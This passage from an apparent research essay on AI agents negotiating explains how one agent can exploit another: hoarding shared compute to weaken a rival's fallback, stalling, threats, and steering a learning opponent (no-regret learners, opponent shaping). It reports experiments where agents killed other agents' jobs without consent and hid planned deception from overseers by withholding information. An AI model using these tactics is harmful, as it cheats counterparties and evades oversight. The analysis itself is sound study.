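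However, profiting from a mistake is manipulation only if the agent also chose the act for its effect on that particular weakness. A chess player who makes sound moves and wins because the opponent blunders hasn't manipulated anyone. The program behind EvoEmo selected emotional sequences because they worked on a particular seller, so its policies meet both conditions. As a seller, o3 posted its opening price before the buyer had said anything, so it could not have fitted that price to the buyer's weaknesses. It took 67.7 percent of the surplus from buyers that were copies of itself and 88.4 percent from buyers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and much of that gap seems to reflect how well the buyers resisted. Its later concessions could respond to each buyer, but working out what a buyer will pay is an ordinary part of selling.

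The last column of the table is more troubling. The figures in Bergemann and colleagues imply that sellers accepted prices below their own limits 55 times in the 5,000 negotiations where no good deal existed, and that 50 of those sales were to o3. Of the sales to o3, GPT-4.1 made 23 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 19, despite explicit instructions never to accept a loss. The researchers attribute this to o3's aggressive bargaining, but the rates don't show which words or numbers led the sellers to accept.

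In the running example, this would be like B signing for 15 when it could make 20 alone. B would end up 5 worse off than if A had never turned up, whereas a 60/40 split leaves it better off. o3 could not see the sellers' limits, so it could not know that they were losing money. An automatic profit check would prevent such losses without anyone having to decide whether A did anything wrong, but it would not prevent a 60/40 split, which is well within B's limit.

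### Knowing a weakness and using it

To fit a tactic to an opponent, a negotiator must know something about the opponent and act on that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately. A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one agent or both, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B for the main experiments and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

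In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. But when only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. The seller used what it knew to please the buyer and failed to ask for enough in return. With both sides informed, their combined score rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal outcome counts as 1. The final terms followed the first price proposed much more closely than they followed what the agents valued.

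Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state, before every offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in exchange. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. So these models could describe an opponent's interests and write down a sensible trade, but they could not keep up a strategy over several turns. This is also a reason to doubt that recognising an anchor would be enough to protect B from it.

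The result is only partly reassuring because it covers just two models and concerns information about preferences, not psychological weak spots. In the auctions run by Erdogan and colleagues, newer models that had the other side's exact figures used them to demand more. Ordinary training may partly explain why the sellers were so accommodating. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) argues that general-purpose models concede needlessly because their developers trained them to be polite and cooperative.

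A developer can remove that habit through training. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer with 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, was trained to bargain with a reward based on its surplus and on closing deals. It took 84 percent of the surplus in the deals it made, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model. A more capable model is therefore not always a better bargainer. Liang and Xu found something similar when they doubled the retail price in their game. Buyers running on two smaller OpenAI models took a larger share of the surplus than before, but GPT-5.2's share stayed about the same because it left more for the seller.

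The trained buyer is also harder to classify than o3. Its reward, like the score in EvoEmo, is the same whether a gain comes from better reasoning or from an opponent's bad habits. The buyer could reach the same 84 percent share by learning patience or by learning whatever tone makes a particular seller give in. To distinguish the two, an evaluator would have to test the buyer against unfamiliar and more careful sellers and see how much of its advantage remained.

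### Who should bear the cost of a weak agent

There is a good case for letting the more skilled agent keep its advantage. If A had to settle for 50 because B negotiates badly, A would have to judge B's competence and then give away its own firm's money. Neither firm would have a reason to improve its agent, even though B's firm chose B and could choose a better agent.

That last argument is weaker for firms that can't afford a better agent or don't know they need one. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that weaker sellers made up to 14 percent less profit than in negotiations between equals. Careful instructions may not close the gap. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for the company's employees, and researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The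 choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

Human professions have rules for contests between unequal representatives. A lawyer may argue better than the other side's lawyer, but may not lie to the other side or threaten it. Anthropic has started asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party, according to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic.

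## Taking shared resources before a deal

In pre-emptive acquisition, an agent takes a shared resource before or during the talks to worsen the other agent's fallback. Unlike lies, selected facts and pressure, this tactic doesn't depend on messages, and the agent can then negotiate with complete honesty about what remains.

### How a lower fallback moves the split

The equal-split formula is easier to use here in a rearranged form:

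A's payoff = ½ × total + ½ × (A's fallback − B's fallback)

How far the split moves from 50/50 depends only on the gap between the two fallbacks. If A fills the pool and B's fallback drops from 20 to zero, the gap is 20 and A gets 50 + 10 = 60, so A gains half of what B's fallback loses. If A can also use the extra computing time to raise its own fallback from 20 to 40, the gap doubles and the split becomes 70/30.

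| What A does | A's fallback | B's fallback | Joint gain | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the pool | 20 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Fills it with useless jobs at no cost | 20 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Takes it all and uses it | 40 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Fills it with useless jobs that cost 6 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 54 | 40 |
| Fills it at no cost, but the joint order suffers | 20 | 0 | 85 | 52.50 | 32.50 |

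The last two rows show that A can profit from pure waste. A gains from running useless jobs as long as they cost less than 10, which is half the drop in B's fallback. At a cost of 6, the firms end up with a combined 94 instead of 100, but A is still 4 better off than if it had left the pool alone. Damage to the joint order does not necessarily deter A either, because B bears half of it. A would stop profiting only once the joint gain had shrunk by 20, as much as B's fallback did.

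All this assumes that both firms keep working from the pool while they talk. If they could work alone only after ending the talks for good, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's reasoning implies that firm A would gain nothing by filling the pool.

### Threatening to take instead of taking

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the earlier bargaining theory to situations involving threats. In his procedure, as Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) describe it in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, each player first declares what it will do if the talks break down, and the two threats together fix the disagreement point. The players then cooperate and share the gains over that point.

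When the players can pay each other, the result is half of the largest possible total plus or minus half of a number d, which measures the difference in their power to threaten. To find d, one imagines a contest in which each player tries only to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

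| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 has the stronger threat in this game, even though the possible payoffs are symmetric and neither player can guarantee itself more than zero. In the top row player 1 is always 1 ahead, whichever column player 2 chooses, and in the bottom row it is always 1 behind. Player 1 can therefore threaten to play Top and be sure of a lead of 1 if they fail to agree. That makes d equal to 1, so player 1 gets 2 of the best total of 3 instead of half.

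In the example of the two purchasing agents, suppose A threatens to fill the pool at a cost of 6, but only if the talks fail. A's fallback becomes 14 and B's becomes zero, so the gap between them is 14 and A gets 57. A gets only 54 by filling the pool in advance, because it then has to pay for the jobs. The threat improves A's share as long as carrying it out would cost less than 20, which is B's whole loss, while filling the pool in advance helps A only if it costs less than half that loss. If B can make the same threat at the same cost, the threats cancel out and the split returns to 50/50.

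B may not believe the threat, because once the talks have failed, A would lose 6 by hurting B and gain nothing. Nash's theory assumes that players must carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the same two players meet repeatedly under contracts. An agent that negotiates with B only once can't rely on repeated dealings, so it may prefer to fill the pool before the talks, since B can see that the pool is full.

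Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory to larger groups and apply it to "spoilers", people whose position is valuable because they can obstruct others, such as a municipal employee who can hold up construction permits. When the output of a very large number of people depends on one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25 percent of that output under the theory. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 percent, but if either's approval is enough, they are together worth only 8.5 percent. By the same logic, A's hold over B would weaken sharply if B could use a second pool that someone else controlled.

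Penalties also reduce a spoiler's power. If the regulator faces an expected penalty, such as a fine, equal to a fraction c of the output lost when it refuses approval, its position is worth (1 − c)² of its original value. A penalty equal to half the lost output therefore removes three quarters of the position's value, but the regulator can still gain from obstruction.

### The same tactic in ordinary markets

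Economists call a closely related tactic "raising rivals' costs", a name Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave it in 1983. A company may buy more of an input than it needs, or bid up the price, so that its competitors have to pay more too. The purchase can look wasteful on its own but still be profitable if it hurts the competitors enough.

A lawsuit over timber shows how hard this is to prove. The sawmill Ross-Simmons accused its much larger competitor Weyerhaeuser of overpaying for alder logs in order to drive it out of business. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a plaintiff in such a case must show that the buyer paid so much that it sold its own products at a loss, and that it was likely to recover that loss later. The Court set the standard high because companies also bid aggressively for ordinary reasons, such as needing the logs. A would recover its loss sooner than a timber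 company would, because it could do so in its deal with B without waiting for a competitor to go out of business.

Pre-emption can also mean acquiring something so that a rival can't have it. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this in 1982 for patents. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but if a rival patented a substitute, each would earn 40. The patent is worth 40 to the rival and 60 to the monopolist, which is the profit it would otherwise lose. The monopolist therefore outbids the rival and may then leave the patent unused. It has this advantage because competition would reduce the two firms' combined profit. A has no such advantage over B. Each would gain 10 by filling the pool and lose 10 if the other filled it, so both have a reason to fill it first.

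### Delay

A can also use up B's time and budget. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) names two justifications for an even split: Nash's conditions and Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model. In Rubinstein's model, the two sides take turns making offers, with no limit on rounds, and a gain loses some of its value with each round of waiting. After one round, a gain keeps a fraction dA of its value for A and a fraction dB for B. A higher fraction means a more patient side.

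1. B accepts any offer that is at least as good as waiting a round and making its own. A therefore offers exactly dB times what B would get as the proposer.
2. B reasons in the same way when it proposes, and offers A exactly dA times what A would get as the proposer.
3. Let x be A's share when A proposes and y be B's share when B proposes. Then 1 − x = dB × y and 1 − y = dA × x.

Solving the two equations gives the share of whoever moves first, here A:

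x = (1 − dB) / (1 − dA × dB)

If both values are 0.9, A gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 53 percent, of the surplus, slightly more than half because it moves first. If B's value falls to 0.8 while A's stays at 0.9, A gets 0.2 / 0.28, or 71 percent. In the running example, where the surplus over the two fallbacks is 60, this raises A's total from 51.6 to 62.9, although neither fallback has changed. A would still get 64 percent of the surplus if B made the opening offer.

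The advantage of moving first disappears when offers follow each other quickly, as they do between software agents. With both values at 0.99, the first mover gets only 50.3 percent. The advantage of being more patient remains, however. If 0.9 and 0.8 are the fractions of value left after a full day instead of after one round, and the agents exchange offers every second, A's share settles at about 68 percent, whoever starts.

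So A benefits from anything that makes waiting more expensive for B. It could ask for a new quotation after every small change, hold the talks in the week when B's firm is short of cash, or send long drafts that B's firm pays to have its model read. Rubinstein also considered the case in which each round costs a side a fixed sum, which is closer to a bill for running a model than a percentage loss is. In that case, Rubinstein's theory predicts that A takes the whole surplus if it moves first and its cost per round is even slightly lower than B's.

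Delay can also lower a fallback. If B's fallback of 20 were another supplier's quote that expired on Friday, A could stall until Monday, and the split would be 60/40, just as if A had filled the pool.

A side that stalls may lose the deal. In Rubinstein's model, the two sides know each other's patience and agree at once, so A gets its larger share just by being more patient, without having to stall. Rasmusen's own model includes the risk of losing the deal. Each side chooses how tough to be, being tougher makes breakdown more likely, and the more risk-averse side ends up with less. There is little sign so far that language models stall on purpose. The agents in Liang and Xu's game, for example, settled quickly.

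### Four reasons for emptying a pool

A full pool reduces B's fallback to zero whatever A's reason for filling it, and the reasons can be quite different.

| Case | What A does | What would make A stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Runs jobs that its firm needs this week | Finishing the jobs |
| A race | Takes more than it needs because other users would take it first | Assurance that the others will hold back |
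| Hoarding | Books hours that it may want next month | Assurance of getting time next month |
| Taking to weaken | Runs throwaway jobs so that B can't work alone | Learning that B has another pool |

The behavioural test of intention that Sahbane, Ward and Åslund use for deception also applies here. We can consider whether A would still have filled the pool if B's fallback had been zero anyway. A would have done so if it needed the computing time, feared a shortage or was saving hours for later, but not if its aim was to weaken B.

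Mixed motives are harder to classify. Suppose A's firm has a backlog of old jobs that would cost 6 to run and produce results worth 4, so it would normally leave them alone. Just before the talks, A runs all of them, losing 2 on the jobs and gaining 10 in the deal. In the pool's records, the jobs appear as real work submitted by a paying customer, but A would not have run any of them without the negotiation. To prove this, someone would have to know what the backlog was worth to A's firm, and A has no reason to tell them.

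### What language models do with shared resources

Most of the experiments concern races. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, simulated four electricity users who have a surplus by day and a shortage by night. Four copies of one language model made their decisions. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and could cover 7.25 from its own daytime surplus, so the four together needed 11 from a shared reserve. The reserve refilled every day according to a rule that biologists use for fish stocks:

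Refill = r × level × (1 − level / capacity)

The refill is largest when the reserve is half full. In the harder of the two main scarcity conditions, where r was 0.611 and the capacity was 60, the refill was 9.17 at a level of 30, about 5.1 at a level of 10, and zero when the reserve was empty. Heavy use therefore reduces what the reserve can supply later, and it also wore down the capacity. To keep the reserve at its starting level of 30, each user would have had to manage with about half a kilowatt-hour less per night, under 5 percent of its needs.

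All three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) kept the reserve healthy as long as the largest possible refill covered the demand. In the harder scarcity condition, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs, usually well before the end of the 24 rounds. They had been told to keep their own electricity supply going throughout the run, and warned that heavy draws could reduce future capacity for everyone.

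Selfishness alone does not explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do under the same conditions. Users who valued each round at 95 percent of the one before sustained the reserve, while those who valued it at 90 percent drained it much as the language models did. The agents behaved like the impatient users, perhaps because they planned poorly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but made no significant difference for the other two models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small models, and their larger versions might do better.

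The agents could not talk or trade, and none could see how much the others drew, so none was in a position to drain the reserve as a move against another. The same was true of an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which agents managed job queues for a system of limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes such failures to the agents' similarity, since agents that run on the same model tend to make the same decision at the same moment.

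Piatti and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that most groups of language models in their GovSim simulation overused a renewable resource and failed to preserve it. Agents can also underuse resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services that could complete eight jobs between them, and some of the capacity went unused. The groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. This fits Anthropic's explanation, since agents that think alike will crowd into one service and leave the other idle.

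*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that could communicate and found poor coordination more than greed. It gave between four and sixteen simulated researchers an agent each and one shared overnight budget for running AI jobs. In one scenario the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), but the budget was 100 million. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30 percent of the best achievable total, while a single agent acting for everyone reached 64 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 12 and 32 percent.

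Much of the shortfall came from agents that did nothing and from jobs that consumed tokens without finishing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size, which suggests that no agent had taken responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

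In this study, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models killed another agent's jobs, or cut them to nothing, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run without agreement or notice. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. (Sonnet 5 also judged whether the victims had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.) These takeovers were the closest thing in these experiments to an act aimed at another agent, but stopping another agent's job is direct interference, which the non-interference rule already forbids. The takeovers may not have been hostile either. Runs with them usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so the agents may have been making room for more valuable work.

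The clearest evidence of hoarding comes from a simulation that Shi and colleagues used for their work on strategic silence, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) describes the simulation in full. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered food, water and gold in a small world for ten rounds. A shared settlement used one unit each of food and water per round and died if either ran out. In some groups, all four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive, while in others each agent's goal was to end with more resources than any other.

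| | Goal: keep the settlement alive | Goal: end with the most resources |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Share of actions spent gathering | 56% | 71% |
| Share of actions spent depositing in the settlement | 17% | 9% |
| Settlements that survived | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

The competitive agents stopped talking and kept what they found. They planned deception in about a quarter of their turns, but sent no deceptive message in 93 percent of those turns. Usually they withheld what they had seen, so an overseer who read only their messages would have judged them fairly honest.

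Shi had told these agents to accumulate, so their doing so is not very surprising. The goal was also relative, so an agent could in principle have come out ahead by depriving the others as well as by gathering more for itself. The experiment doesn't separate the two motives. The agents also had nothing to bargain over, so a smaller stock could not weaken anyone's position in a negotiation. The results come from one model at a low reasoning setting.

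These experiments provide evidence of overuse, idle capacity, hoarding and open sabotage, but none tests whether an agent will deplete a resource to weaken a bargaining partner. A simple test would give pairs of agents a shared pool and tell only half of the pairs that they will negotiate afterwards. If the agents that expect to negotiate take more, and fill the pool with jobs of little value, they are probably doing so because of the talks. A second comparison could vary whether the partner has access to another pool. Current models may well not think of the tactic. The older models in *LLM Rationalis?* paid little attention even to their own fallbacks.

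### Enough and as good

Whether A acted fairly need not depend on its motive. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke proposed a test based mainly on what is left for others. He argued that people may make unowned things their own by working on them, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" in common. He added that nobody should take more than they can use before it spoils.

The condition about spoilage applies to throwaway jobs. An hour of computing time that produces nothing useful is wasted, like fruit left to rot, and one can object to the waste without knowing anything about B. But A can avoid the objection by running jobs that are slightly useful to somebody.

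The main condition, known as the Lockean proviso, is easy to satisfy if the pool has room to spare and nearly impossible if it does not, because every hour that A takes is then an hour less for B. Robert Nozick showed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how this problem extends back to the first person who fenced a field. Suppose someone takes the last available piece of land. The next person finds nothing, so the taking breaks the condition. But whoever took the second-to-last piece left the last taker unable to take anything legitimately, and so broke it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier taking.

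Nozick therefore weakened the condition. People may take something if others end up no worse off than if it had stayed open to everyone, and they may compensate anyone who would otherwise lose. Under this version, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like for a drink.

Nozick's version gives two answers about the pool, depending on whether one applies it to the final deal or to B's fallback. Judged by the deal, A has done nothing wrong, because B gets 40, more than the 20 it could make alone from an open pool. Judged by the fallback, A owes compensation, because B's fallback fell from 20 to zero when A filled the pool.

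An advantage of the second reading is that A may use as much of the pool as it has work for but gains no bargaining power by doing so. Suppose A can use the whole pool to make 40 alone, takes it, and guarantees B a payment of 20 if the talks fail. A's fallback is then 40 − 20 = 20 and B's is also 20, so the split is 50/50.

G. A. Cohen's objection to Nozick explains why the first reading is too generous. Cohen imagined two people who live off common land until one takes all of it and hires the other for slightly more than they used to earn. Nobody is worse off, so Nozick's condition is met, but the owner keeps nearly all the gains from organising the work. Similarly, A could take the pool, offer B 21 of the 100 and keep 79. Cohen pointed out that comparing the outcome only with the earlier situation ignores other possible arrangements. B might have taken the pool first, or the two might have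 owned it jointly, each needing the other's consent to use it. Joint ownership would put both fallbacks at zero and restore the even split.

Another objection is that the proviso doesn't depend on A's reasons. A firm that fills the pool in a real emergency fails the test, but an agent passes if it tries to starve B and leaves enough by mistake. This may be an advantage when writing a rule for software, because B's remaining access is much easier to measure than A's motives. Locke and Nozick were also writing about things that nobody owned yet, whereas a computing pool has an operator who can allocate capacity in advance with quotas or an auction. The proviso is therefore most useful where the operator's terms don't say how much one customer may take.

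## Exploiting how another agent learns

When two agents bargain repeatedly, each can learn from earlier rounds, and one can choose its moves to influence what the other learns. Game theorists call a series of encounters with the same choices and payoffs a repeated game.

Suppose agents A and B negotiate every week for a year over combining their firms' orders. A deal gives the firms 100 to divide, and without one each firm makes 20. A never offers B more than 40. B holds out for 50 in the first few weeks, so there is no deal. B then learns that it makes more by accepting 40 than by holding out, and it accepts 40 from then on.

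A also loses out while teaching B this lesson. Compared with an even split, A loses 30 in each week without a deal and gains 10 in each week at 60/40. Over 52 weeks, A comes out ahead if B gives in after fewer than 13 weeks. A does this without lying, withholding facts or touching the shared pool.

### Regret

The usual measure of a learner is its regret, which is what it would have earned by repeating its best single action every round, minus what it actually earned. If B holds out for ten weeks, it earns 200. It would have earned 400 by accepting every week, so its regret is 200, or 20 per week. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever its opponent does. B meets this standard only if it eventually accepts nearly every week.

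Simple algorithms can do this. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, describes one called exponential weights. In its simplest setting, it doubles an action's weight whenever that action pays 1 or would have paid 1, and it picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. The randomness is essential because if a learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, an opponent that predicts its choices can keep its payoff at zero, even when either of two fixed actions would have paid off half the time.

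Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it leaves out how the opponent would have responded to different moves, which matters in bargaining. A might have given in if B had held out for a thirteenth week, but B's regret doesn't include that possibility because A never actually offered more than 40. B can therefore have no regret and still have missed a better deal.

### What a committed opponent can secure

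In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) worked out how much a player can earn if it knows that its opponent is a no-regret learner. They compared this with the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn by openly committing to a possibly randomized strategy when the opponent plays its best response.

In the weekly negotiations, suppose A can commit to any offer and B can only accept or refuse. B does best to accept anything above 20, so A's Stackelberg value is 80. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the game, a player can secure almost its whole Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. For A and B, the argument goes as follows:

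1. A makes the same offer every week and leaves B a small margin over its fallback, for example by offering 21.
2. B loses 1 every time it refuses.
3. B's average regret has to shrink towards zero, so B can refuse in only a vanishing share of weeks.
4. A's average therefore approaches 79, and A can get as close to 80 as it likes by narrowing the margin.

So a learner that meets the usual standard can end up with 21 out of 100, a much more uneven split than 60/40. But A gets this result by committing to its demand, and B's learning only makes that commitment effective. If B were perfectly rational and believed A would never move, it would accept 21 in the first week. If B's firm could commit first to refusing anything below 79, the positions would be reversed.

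### A game with three choices

Whether A can earn more than its Stackelberg value depends on how B learns. Exponential weights and many other popular algorithms are "mean-based", which means that they nearly always choose whatever has paid best in total so far. Deng and colleagues show that a player can beat its Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner in the following game. A picks the row, B picks the column, and each cell lists A's payoff first. (The 0.1 stands for a number that they let shrink towards zero.)

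| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A gains only when it plays Bottom and B plays Right, and no open commitment gives it a positive expected payoff. If A commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, B's best response is Mid and A loses 2. If A commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, B may respond with Right, but A then loses at least as much in the top row as it gains in the bottom one. A's Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

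Suppose A and B play 1,000 rounds, and B always picks the column with the highest total so far. A plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | A plays | B plays | A earns | B's totals at the end for Left, Mid and Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

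A earns nothing in the first 500 rounds, but Mid's total falls to −500 in that time. When A switches to Bottom, Mid immediately becomes B's best reply, but its total is too low for B to choose it. B stays with Left until Left loses its lead, then moves to Right. Mid catches up only in the last round. By then A has earned 900, whereas it could have earned at most zero by openly committing to a strategy.

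A real mean-based learner would switch columns more gradually, which would slightly reduce A's payoff. But A doesn't need to know which mean-based algorithm B uses, because the same plan works against all of them.

B has zero regret, so by the ordinary standard it has done nothing wrong. It gained 50 in the first half, lost 50 just after A's switch, and earned nothing from then on, for a total of zero. Playing Mid or Right in every round would also have earned zero, and playing Left would have lost 450.

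### Swap regret

A stricter measure, swap regret, does show B's mistake. It is how much a learner would have gained by choosing a replacement for each of its actions and playing that replacement every time it had used the original. B played Right 450 times, always while A was playing Bottom. Mid would have given B a payoff of 1 each time, so B's swap regret is 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, its opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The reasoning groups the rounds by what B played. In the rounds where B played Right, A used some mixture of Top and Bottom. If B has no swap regret, Right was a best response to that mixture, so A could have earned the same average by committing to the mixture openly. No commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value, so A's average in those rounds can't exceed it. The same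 holds when B played Left or Mid.

A's plan fails against such a learner because, as Hartline explains, the learner keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When B first switches to Right, it starts a new record. After one round against Bottom, that record shows −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right. B soon moves to Mid, and A loses 2 per round. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to build this kind of learner by running one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action.

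Any no-regret learner is equally safe in a game where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The same is true when the learner has only two actions, because no regret then implies no swap regret.

An agent can abuse trust by being honest first and lying later. Suppose B can either trust what A says about its fallback or check it, which lowers B's payoff by 5. When A is honest, B gets 50 by trusting and 45 by checking. When A falsely claims a fallback of 40, B gets 40 by trusting and 45 by checking. If A is honest for 26 weeks, trusting leads checking by 130 in B's totals. A then lies for 26 weeks. Each lie reduces the lead by 5, so trusting stays ahead until the year ends.

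A averages 55 over the year. But B has only two actions here, and A's Stackelberg value is also 55. If A announced that it would lie at random half the time, B would do as well by trusting as by checking. Building trust and then abusing it therefore earns A no more than announcing that policy would.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse of the protection result in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. For any learner whose swap regret can reach R, they construct a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value. In games of this simple kind, low swap regret is therefore exactly what a learner needs to avoid this sort of exploitation.

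### Private information, slow learning and several learners

Real negotiations are usually more complicated. B's fallback may change from week to week, for example, and only B may know what it is. Games with such private information are called Bayesian games. Mansour and colleagues show that an opponent in these games can still beat its Stackelberg value if B takes the obvious approach of running a separate no-swap-regret learner for each possible fallback.

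They propose a stronger condition, "polytope swap regret", which applies to whole plans. A plan specifies what B will do at every possible fallback, and the learner must not be able to gain by replacing one plan with another. This condition is enough to protect B, but the number of plans grows very fast. Three actions and ten possible fallbacks give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans. Hartline reports that Bayesian games and games with several steps, such as haggling, still require conditions stronger than no swap regret.

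Braverman and colleagues proved in 2018 that a seller can exploit a buyer that uses a mean-based learning algorithm by designing a series of auctions that changes over time and leaves the buyer with no net gain.

The protection also takes effect slowly. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 100, the best general bound that Hartline quotes guarantees average swap regret below 1 only after about 130,000 rounds, or 2,500 years of weekly negotiations. This is a worst-case bound, so a learner may do much better in practice.

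In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider a platform owner who wants to take as much profit as possible from sellers whose pricing algorithms learn. They prove that the owner may still gain by manipulating the sellers as a group, even if every seller has no swap regret. Some algorithms protect the whole group, but they must compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own) every round, which is thought to be infeasible in large games. The problem would be easier if the sellers could secretly coordinate their random choices, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share.

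### Opponent shaping

Deng and colleagues worked out A's plan in the three-column game by hand. In research on opponent shaping, agents learn to find such plans themselves. Opponent shaping means choosing actions to influence how another agent learns.

Much of this research uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, they earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does in that round, so two ordinary learners usually end up defecting against each other.

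Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the first well-known method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour to do better against its opponent's current behaviour. A LOLA agent also calculates how its behaviour will change the opponent's next adjustment. Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. However, LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule and predicts only one adjustment ahead. The computation it needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

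M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), published in 2022, dropped the first two of these requirements. It treats a whole series of games as one long game, during which the opponent keeps learning. The shaping agent's score is its total over the series, so it can learn to give something up early to gain more later. M-FOS did better than LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, but its two-level design was hard to scale.

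In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Both players ran on gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, and answered with a single letter in each round. After each 20-round episode, the opponent updated its parameters to raise its score, using a standard training method. The shaper updated only after every five episodes, so its score included the effects of the opponent's learning. Its prompt also contained a running count of each outcome. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, then had each trained pair play 100 games.

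| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Without a shaper, both players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma learned to defect and earned an average of 1 point per round. With a shaper, the opponent kept cooperating while the shaper defected almost all the time. The shaper started fairly cooperative, quickly became less so, held steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating.

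The opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it earned only 0.1. It was far from a no-regret learner as defined above, since defecting would have earned it 1 more in every round in which it cooperated. The shaper therefore beat a weaker learner than the ones in the theorems, which is only mildly reassuring because the opponent used an ordinary method for training language models.

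The extra information in the shaper's prompt does not explain the result, because both players still ended up earning 1 when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave similar counts to a player with ordinary training. Shaping also worked against opponents that initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time, and the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99.

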